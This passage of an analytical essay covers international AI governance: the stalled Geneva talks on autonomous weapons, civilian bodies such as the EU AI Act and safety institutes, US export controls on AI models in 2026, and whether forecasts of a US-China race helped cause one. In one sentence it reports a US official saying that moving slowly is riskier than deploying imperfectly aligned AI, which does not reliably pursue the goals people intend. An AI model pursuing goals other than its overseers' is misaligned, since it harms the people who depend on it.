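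The new mandate is a small gain over the 2023 one. The experts were then to draft elements of an instrument, and now they are to draft the instrument itself by a deadline. But the new mandate uses the same verb that states had already used in 2021. The consensus rule still applies, so Russia can block the result in 2028 as easily as it blocked the word in 2026.

### A treaty without the great powers

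The obvious alternative is a treaty outside the convention, which In den Bosch named in March as a risk if the talks failed. Campaigners have won such treaties twice. When consensus talks on landmines produced only weak limits, a group of states led by Canada negotiated a full ban, which 122 governments signed in December 1997. Norway led a similar effort that produced a ban on cluster munitions in 2008.

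The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. The bans still had some influence on states outside them, since the United States largely stopped using both weapons. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024, and several European members left the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

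A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably follow the same course. The 98 states could write strong rules quickly, but they would apply to few of the armies closest to fielding the weapons. Ukraine would have to choose between joining the treaty and developing the software that makes its drones resistant to jamming. A treaty might make such weapons harder to sell and less respectable to own. But it would not stop the competition among major military powers that the 2015 signatories had in mind.

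### Civilian rules and bodies

Governments have been much quicker to create civilian institutions for AI. Most of these institutions can give advice, run tests or hold meetings, but very few can force anyone to act.

| Institution | What it can do | Did anyone foresee it in 2015 to 2017? |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, 2016 | Publish advice that its members may ignore | It began in the period |
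| EU AI Act, 2024 | Ban some uses and fine companies | Partly: the European Parliament asked for rules and an agency in 2017 |
| Safety summits, from 2023 | Issue declarations | No well-known forecast |
| Safety institutes, from 2023 | Test models, mostly with the companies' consent | No well-known forecast |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue, 2025 | Publish reports and hold meetings | No well-known forecast |
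| US-China dialogue, 2026 | Hold talks and report incidents | Only as general advice to talk |
| White House accord, 2026 | Record companies' promises | No well-known forecast |

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to study good practice and explain AI to the public. Its many members now include universities, charities and companies, and it publishes guidance on subjects such as synthetic media. Baidu joined in 2018 and left in 2020, so the partnership has had no large Chinese company as a member for most of its existence.

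The EU AI Act is the strongest civilian law on AI. It has been in force since August 2024 and forbids some uses, such as social scoring. Companies that break these bans can be fined up to 7 percent of their worldwide turnover. Companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must assess and reduce its serious risks. American and Chinese companies must comply to sell in the EU.

The European Parliament has the best claim to having foreseen the EU's AI Act. In February 2017 it asked the European Commission to propose civil-law rules on robotics and to consider creating a European agency for robotics and AI. Its members were mainly concerned with liability for injuries caused by robots and driverless cars, and did not address general-purpose models. The Commission set up an AI Office in 2024, which is close to the agency they requested. But the Act, which contains the most binding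 AI rules in the world, exempts military and national-security uses, the subject of most of the forecasts from 2015 to 2017.

China issued binding rules even earlier. In its 2017 plan, the State Council aimed to have a first set of AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessments by 2025. The government met this target two years early, issuing rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. Companies must register public chatbots with the authorities and pass a security assessment. Western readers of the plan paid much more attention to its industrial goals.

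At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models at about the same time. At the Paris summit in February 2025, both countries declined to sign the final declaration, and later that year both removed "safety" from their institutes' names. The institutes have done useful technical work, such as the British tests of models' hacking ability and the American comparisons of US and Chinese models, but they depend largely on companies for access to models.

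In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews the evidence on AI and may not prescribe policy. It resembles the UN's climate panel, and such comparisons became common from 2018, when France and Canada proposed a similar body. In February 2026 only the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's list of members.

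### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest the two governments have come to accepting a limit on military AI. The statement is a sentence in two official summaries, with no way to verify compliance, and neither side gave up anything it was known to want.

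In September 2026 the Trump administration announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" in the title is the administration's name for all AI. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control".

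Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to Voice of America. Even in a signed agreement, "take part" would be vague enough to include a hurried approval.

A channel for reporting incidents may prove more useful than the declarations, because neither side has to give up a weapon or an AI model to use it. Only an incident that embarrasses the government reporting it will show whether the channel works.

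### Radical measures in the United States

Allen and Chan based their forecast of radical measures on history. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. Allen and Chan reasoned that a technology as important as AI would also lead officials to consider steps that would ordinarily seem extreme.

American policy went in the opposite direction for eight years, until 2026. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

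In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June an export-control order took Anthropic's two best models off the market until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), in Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice.

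The description fits, because a company that has seen a rival lose its best products for nearly three weeks will probably not treat a request as optional. But a formal licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a model must do or avoid doing to pass.

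The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is gentler. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, as were those that seven AI companies made to Biden in July 2023. The companies may take the new ones more seriously, since the government has shown that it can take stronger measures.

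Some in the industry now want more regulation. In November Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training runs and require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to their own advantage.

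The Harvard forecast is right. Officials consider many things, so "consider" alone would be a low bar, but the US government went on to act. In 2017 few people would have expected a Republican administration to order an American company to take its main products off the market. The forecast deserves less credit because Allen and Chan gave no date, and they did not name this particular measure. Their nuclear examples involved technology the government owned, whereas in 2026 the government used an export law to control the release of models that private companies had paid for.

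### Why talking came first

The consensus requirement in Geneva, usually given as the reason there are no binding rules, explains why the CCW has not produced a treaty but not why the great powers have accepted no limits elsewhere. They are free to sign agreements with each other but have signed none on military AI. In the landmine talks, states got around the consensus rule, and the countries that would have blocked a ban stayed out of it. A different voting rule can change who writes a treaty, but it cannot make Russia or the United States join.

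A better explanation is how much each kind of body requires its members to give up. Joining a panel or a dialogue takes a few diplomats' time and brings some influence over the discussion, while accepting binding limits on autonomous weapons means giving up something the army may want and trusting rivals to do the same. Most of the 163 states that voted for negotiations have no large programme to give up. States that do have one would now give up more, because the war in Ukraine has made such weapons more useful.

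This may partly explain why the American position hardened, but the evidence isn't enough to separate its effect from that of the change of president in January 2025. Guterres set his target when the United States still voted with the majority.

Binding rules have appeared where one authority already had power over the companies it wanted to regulate. The EU controls access to its market, China's government controls its companies, and the United States controls exports of its chips and, since June, the release of some models. A government can write such rules without a rival's agreement and can drop them just as easily, as Trump did with Biden's order.

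Nuclear arms control partly supports Allen and Chan's view that limits will eventually come. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline and agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons dates from 1968, 23 years after the first bomb. The two countries first agreed to cap long-range missiles in 1972, when each could count the other's launchers by satellite.

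Satellites can spot the largest data centres, but not a setting in a drone's software. Governments could therefore check a limit on training the most capable models more easily than a ban on autonomous weapons, which campaigners have sought since before 2015.

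## Whether the forecasts helped to cause the race

A government's willingness to accept limits on AI depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do, so forecasts of an AI race may have helped to start one. The American sociologist Robert Merton named this effect the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example, depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank is failing, rush to withdraw their money, and so make it fail.

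A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. If an engineer warns that a river will flood a town and the town builds a dam, the flood never comes and the warning looks mistaken.

Both effects make it harder to judge how well a forecaster understood the world, because a forecast can help to cause the event it predicts or prompt action that prevents it. Schmidt's forecast for 2025 was wrong, for example, but American officials who shared his alarm restricted chip sales to China, which probably widened the American lead by some months. The United States also had far more money and compute, so his forecast would probably have been wrong even without the restrictions.

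### From AlphaGo to the chip controls

In their Belfer Center essay, Allison and Schmidt called AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. They wrote that Xi Jinping reacted personally to the match, declared that China had to lead in AI and set the targets. Their only evidence of what Xi thought was a book by Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI start-ups. They also confused two matches, writing in one passage that Lee Sedol lost in 2017 to a later version of AlphaGo, which in fact beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie.

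The evidence is better for a weaker claim, that AlphaGo probably made AI more urgent to officials in Beijing who were already interested in it. In 2017 two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI described AlphaGo's match to *The New York Times* as a sort of Sputnik moment. The State Council had listed AI among the priorities of its Internet Plus programme in July 2015, eight months before the match.

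The White House published three reports on AI between October and December 2016. One included a chart showing that China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers on deep learning. Seven months after the last report, China's State Council wrote in its plan that the major developed countries had made AI a national strategy and were hurrying to issue plans. Chinese officials very likely had the American reports in mind, though the passage doesn't name any country.

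The American reaction to China's 2017 plan is much easier to document. In December 2017, CNAS called Schmidt's speech a "wake-up call" and told its readers to take the plan seriously. People have kept citing the plan's 2030 goal since then. Lin (2026) writes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that it comes up in practically every Congressional briefing on Chinese AI.

Representative Elise Stefanik introduced a bill for a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in March 2018, and Congress created the commission that August. Schmidt chaired it, and Robert Work, who had advocated the Third Offset, was his deputy. Two of the best-known forecasters of the period were now writing official advice, alongside senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

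In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to compete. It asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Pentagon's budget request for AI slightly more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The Biden administration began its chip controls in October 2022. Transformer cites reporting by *Wired* that traces them to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. Matheny and his colleagues might well have pressed for controls without the commission's report.

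| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo moved Xi to order the 2017 plan | A book by an investor, which Allison and Schmidt repeat | Merely asserted |
| AlphaGo made AI more urgent for Chinese officials | Two government advisers, though AI was a priority by 2015 | Plausible |
| The White House reports spurred the plan | The plan mentions other countries' AI strategies | Plausible |
| The plan and Schmidt's speech alarmed Washington | Commentary at the time and years of briefings | Documented |
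| The alarm led Congress to create the commission | Timing, and the choice of Schmidt as chairman | Plausible |
| The commission's report led to the chip controls | Similar recommendations and at least one shared official | Plausible |

Americans later applied the Sputnik comparison to a Chinese model. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recall that within days of the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's Sputnik moment.

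### Talk of a race as a risk of its own

Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), worried about such language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, dated 15 November 2017, the month of Schmidt's speech. They distinguished the dangers of talking about a race, of running one and of somebody winning it. They thought talk alone could make people deliberate less and could set off a real race. A real race, they argued, would tempt developers to cut corners on safety and governance and might raise the risk of war. They accepted that the talk also reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing ambitious goals.

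Their fear about safety now looks justified. According to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), Hegseth ordered the integration of AI into a range of military systems and said that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, which does not reliably pursue the goals people intend.

Companies began citing competition with China almost at once to argue for government money and looser rules. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for general AI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned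 China more than 30 times, in part to argue for relaxing copyright limits on training data. Transformer reports all three cases.

Defence companies had even more to gain. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, telling Wall Street analysts, "We are in an AI arms race". The analysts wanted to know whether Palantir's sales would grow.

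The campaigning has since become more expensive. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority. It had raised more than $125 million by June 2026, according to the historian Ferguson in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). In May, *Wired* reported that a non-profit linked to the fund had secretly financed messages meant to stoke fears about China. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) repeated the story at length. The Chinese government has an obvious interest in the story, but the reporting came from an American magazine.

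This shows that companies used the argument, but it is harder to show that the argument changed policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an academic paper, makes the broadest claim, that the "arms race frame" has limited regulation at home and reduced international initiatives to statements of principle since 2022. The international record doesn't fit this claim well, because the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons were already stuck in 2021 and Russia did the most to block them.

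The domestic record is mixed:

- In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests of powerful models, with the slogan that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the reason he gave was that it regulated models by their size instead of by the risks of their use.
- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws, even though lobbyists had called the ban vital to the race against China.
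- In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order on safety reports. His adviser David Sacks said R1 proved him right, but DeepSeek released R1 on the same day, so it cannot have been the reason.
- On 21 May 2026 Trump postponed his own order on testing new models. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want anything to get in the way. He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

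The May decision is the clearest case of the argument affecting a policy, though Politico reported that Sacks had also lobbied against the order. Ten days after signing the weaker version, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, so fear of China did not prevent drastic intervention.

The China argument also supports opposite policies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses it to call for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia and Sacks use it to argue for selling more American chips abroad. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains why. People who expect a war fought with AI want to keep the best systems away from China and from countries that might pass them on, while people who want to win markets are more like an oil company racing to secure reserves. Because the argument supports both policies, it cannot have determined which one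 a government chose, but it may still have persuaded officials that they had to choose one quickly.

Transformer also has a stake in the subject. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, financed two of the research organisations that the article names as shaping Biden's policy, as the article discloses. The article's author has also co-written work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so their accounts are not independent.

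### What would have happened anyway

The main objection to blaming the forecasts is that China and the United States had many other reasons to compete. The Pentagon announced the Third Offset, its answer to Chinese and Russian military gains, in November 2014, before AlphaGo beat any professional player. In August 2017 Washington opened a trade investigation into how China acquired foreign technology, and the first tariffs followed in July 2018. The restrictions on Huawei in 2019 concerned telephone networks and trade with Iran more than AI. Taiwan, which China claims and the United States arms, makes almost every leading AI chip.

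China's leaders also had a domestic reason to pursue AI. In the Belfer Center essay, Allison and Schmidt argued that the Communist Party saw AI as a way to govern 1.4 billion people without giving up control. A government with that aim would have wanted the technology even if no American had mentioned a race.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave companies in both countries a commercial reason to spend heavily on AI. The rivalry would therefore almost certainly have spread to AI even without the forecasts, as it did to telephone networks, solar panels and chips.

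The forecasts probably had more influence on what American officials thought the contest was about. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in the Biden administration after ChatGPT: that general AI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would hold a lasting advantage. Allen and Chan's scenario of a self-reinforcing lead is an early version of the third idea. In January 2025 Axios reported that Biden's senior staff had weighed every move by whether it would keep China from reaching general AI first.

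Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks this picture of the contest is mostly an American invention. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, he says that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race to general AI is among companies mostly based in the United States.

Chinese policy supports him up to a point. AI+, the government's main AI programme, aims to apply AI across industry and does not mention general AI. The five-year plan of March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" towards it. Nor has the government gathered the country's scarce chips into one project, as a state determined to build general AI first probably would. Nine years after China's 2017 plan, the evidence that American race talk drew Beijing into the same race is weak. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the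 Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar conclusion, but they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold.

### What counts as an arms race

Scholars still use the definition of an arms race that the strategist Colin Gray gave in 1971. In an arms race, as he defined it, two or more adversaries are quickly increasing or improving their weapons, and each shapes its forces in light of what the others have done or may do. Under this definition, two countries that both buy computers because computers are useful are not in an arms race.

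The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson had already put the idea of mutual reaction into equations between the world wars. If x and y are two countries' annual spending on arms, then the first country's spending changes at the rate

dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g

and the second country's follows the same rule with x and y exchanged. The number k measures how strongly a country reacts to its rival's spending, a measures how much its own spending burdens it, and g stands for every reason to arm that doesn't depend on what the rival spends. Spending settles at the level where the rate of change is zero.

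Suppose, with invented numbers, that both countries have a = 0.5, k = 0.25 and g = 10. Each would spend 20 if neither reacted to the other, but because they do react, each spends 40. Now suppose the first country wrongly believes its rival spends twice as much as it really does. The first country's spending settles at 80, and its rival's rises to 60, even though the rival has made no mistake. If both make the same mistake, their spending rises without limit.

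In the equations, race talk and independent causes can both matter. Trade disputes and Taiwan are part of g. Exaggerated claims about a rival work through k·y, so they have the most effect between countries that already react strongly to each other. Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. If he meant military spending, his claim conflicts with the best public estimate, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which in 2021 put the Chinese military's AI spending at more than $1.6 billion a year, about the same as the Pentagon's.

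For 2024, the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI, about 0.2 percent of its total request. For 2026, it requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems together. The two figures are not directly comparable because the second includes many drones, but the growth is still fast enough for the United States to meet the first half of Gray's definition. Nobody outside China has a recent figure for the Chinese military that is good enough to compare.

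Most investment in AI is private, and companies spend mainly to beat each other. Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI, while the Chinese developer Z.ai had raised about $2 billion in total. Ferguson therefore writes of two "barely controlled" races, one among about five companies and the other between the superpowers. Although investment in chatbots is not arms spending, the same models can break into computer networks, so a government may reasonably treat a rival's commercial progress as military progress.

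The United States has reacted to China throughout the last nine years. China has reacted mostly to American actions, such as the chip controls, which led Beijing to push its companies towards domestic chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this a snowball effect and predicts that a cornered China will look for leverage over the United States, possibly in flash points such as the Taiwan Strait. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for the AI industry, two days after OpenAI and its partners had announced a $500 billion plan for American data centres. The bank must have prepared the programme earlier, but it may have timed the announcement as a response.

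Scholars who reject the word "race" usually begin by arguing that AI has no finish line. The United States won the race to the Moon when its astronauts landed, but Arbel and Tokson see no such moment in AI. They add that knowledge leaks so quickly that when a leader speeds up, its competitors often do too. A commentary for the Lowy Institute similarly notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. These are good objections to the promise that somebody will "win", but weaker ones to the term "arms race", because the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 had no finish line either, and each country copied the other's ships.

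AI Impacts, a research group, raises a different objection, that the race could be real and also a mistake. People who are going fast and say they are racing may have misjudged what they stand to gain, like chess champions who play hard at an event that gives prizes for checkers.

By Gray's definition, Russia and Ukraine are in an arms race in drones. The United States and China are in one over chips and probably over military AI. The term doesn't fit general AI yet, because there is good evidence of only one government trying to build it first.

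### The 2026 calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down (Zhou 2026, *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*). Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

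Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and he did not propose that the United States stop alone. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but objects that Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it and never explains how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination. The objection applies equally to Schmidt's 2017 speech.

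Trump answered within a day. Asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). The article appeared in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, whose experts urged Washington to stop treating AI as a contest with one winner.

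The calls show that many people in the race would prefer a slower one, but the companies have not slowed much. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in November. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic and its competitors are continuing their smaller experiments.

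An American company gains little by slowing down alone because its closest competitors are other American companies, some of them only weeks behind. The US government could solve this without China's agreement by imposing the same wait on all of them, as long as the wait was shorter than the American lead over China. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would use up less than half of a seven-month lead. It could use up all of the two-to-three-month lead that Zhang Yaqin estimates, though Chinese companies would have no newer American model to learn from during the wait.
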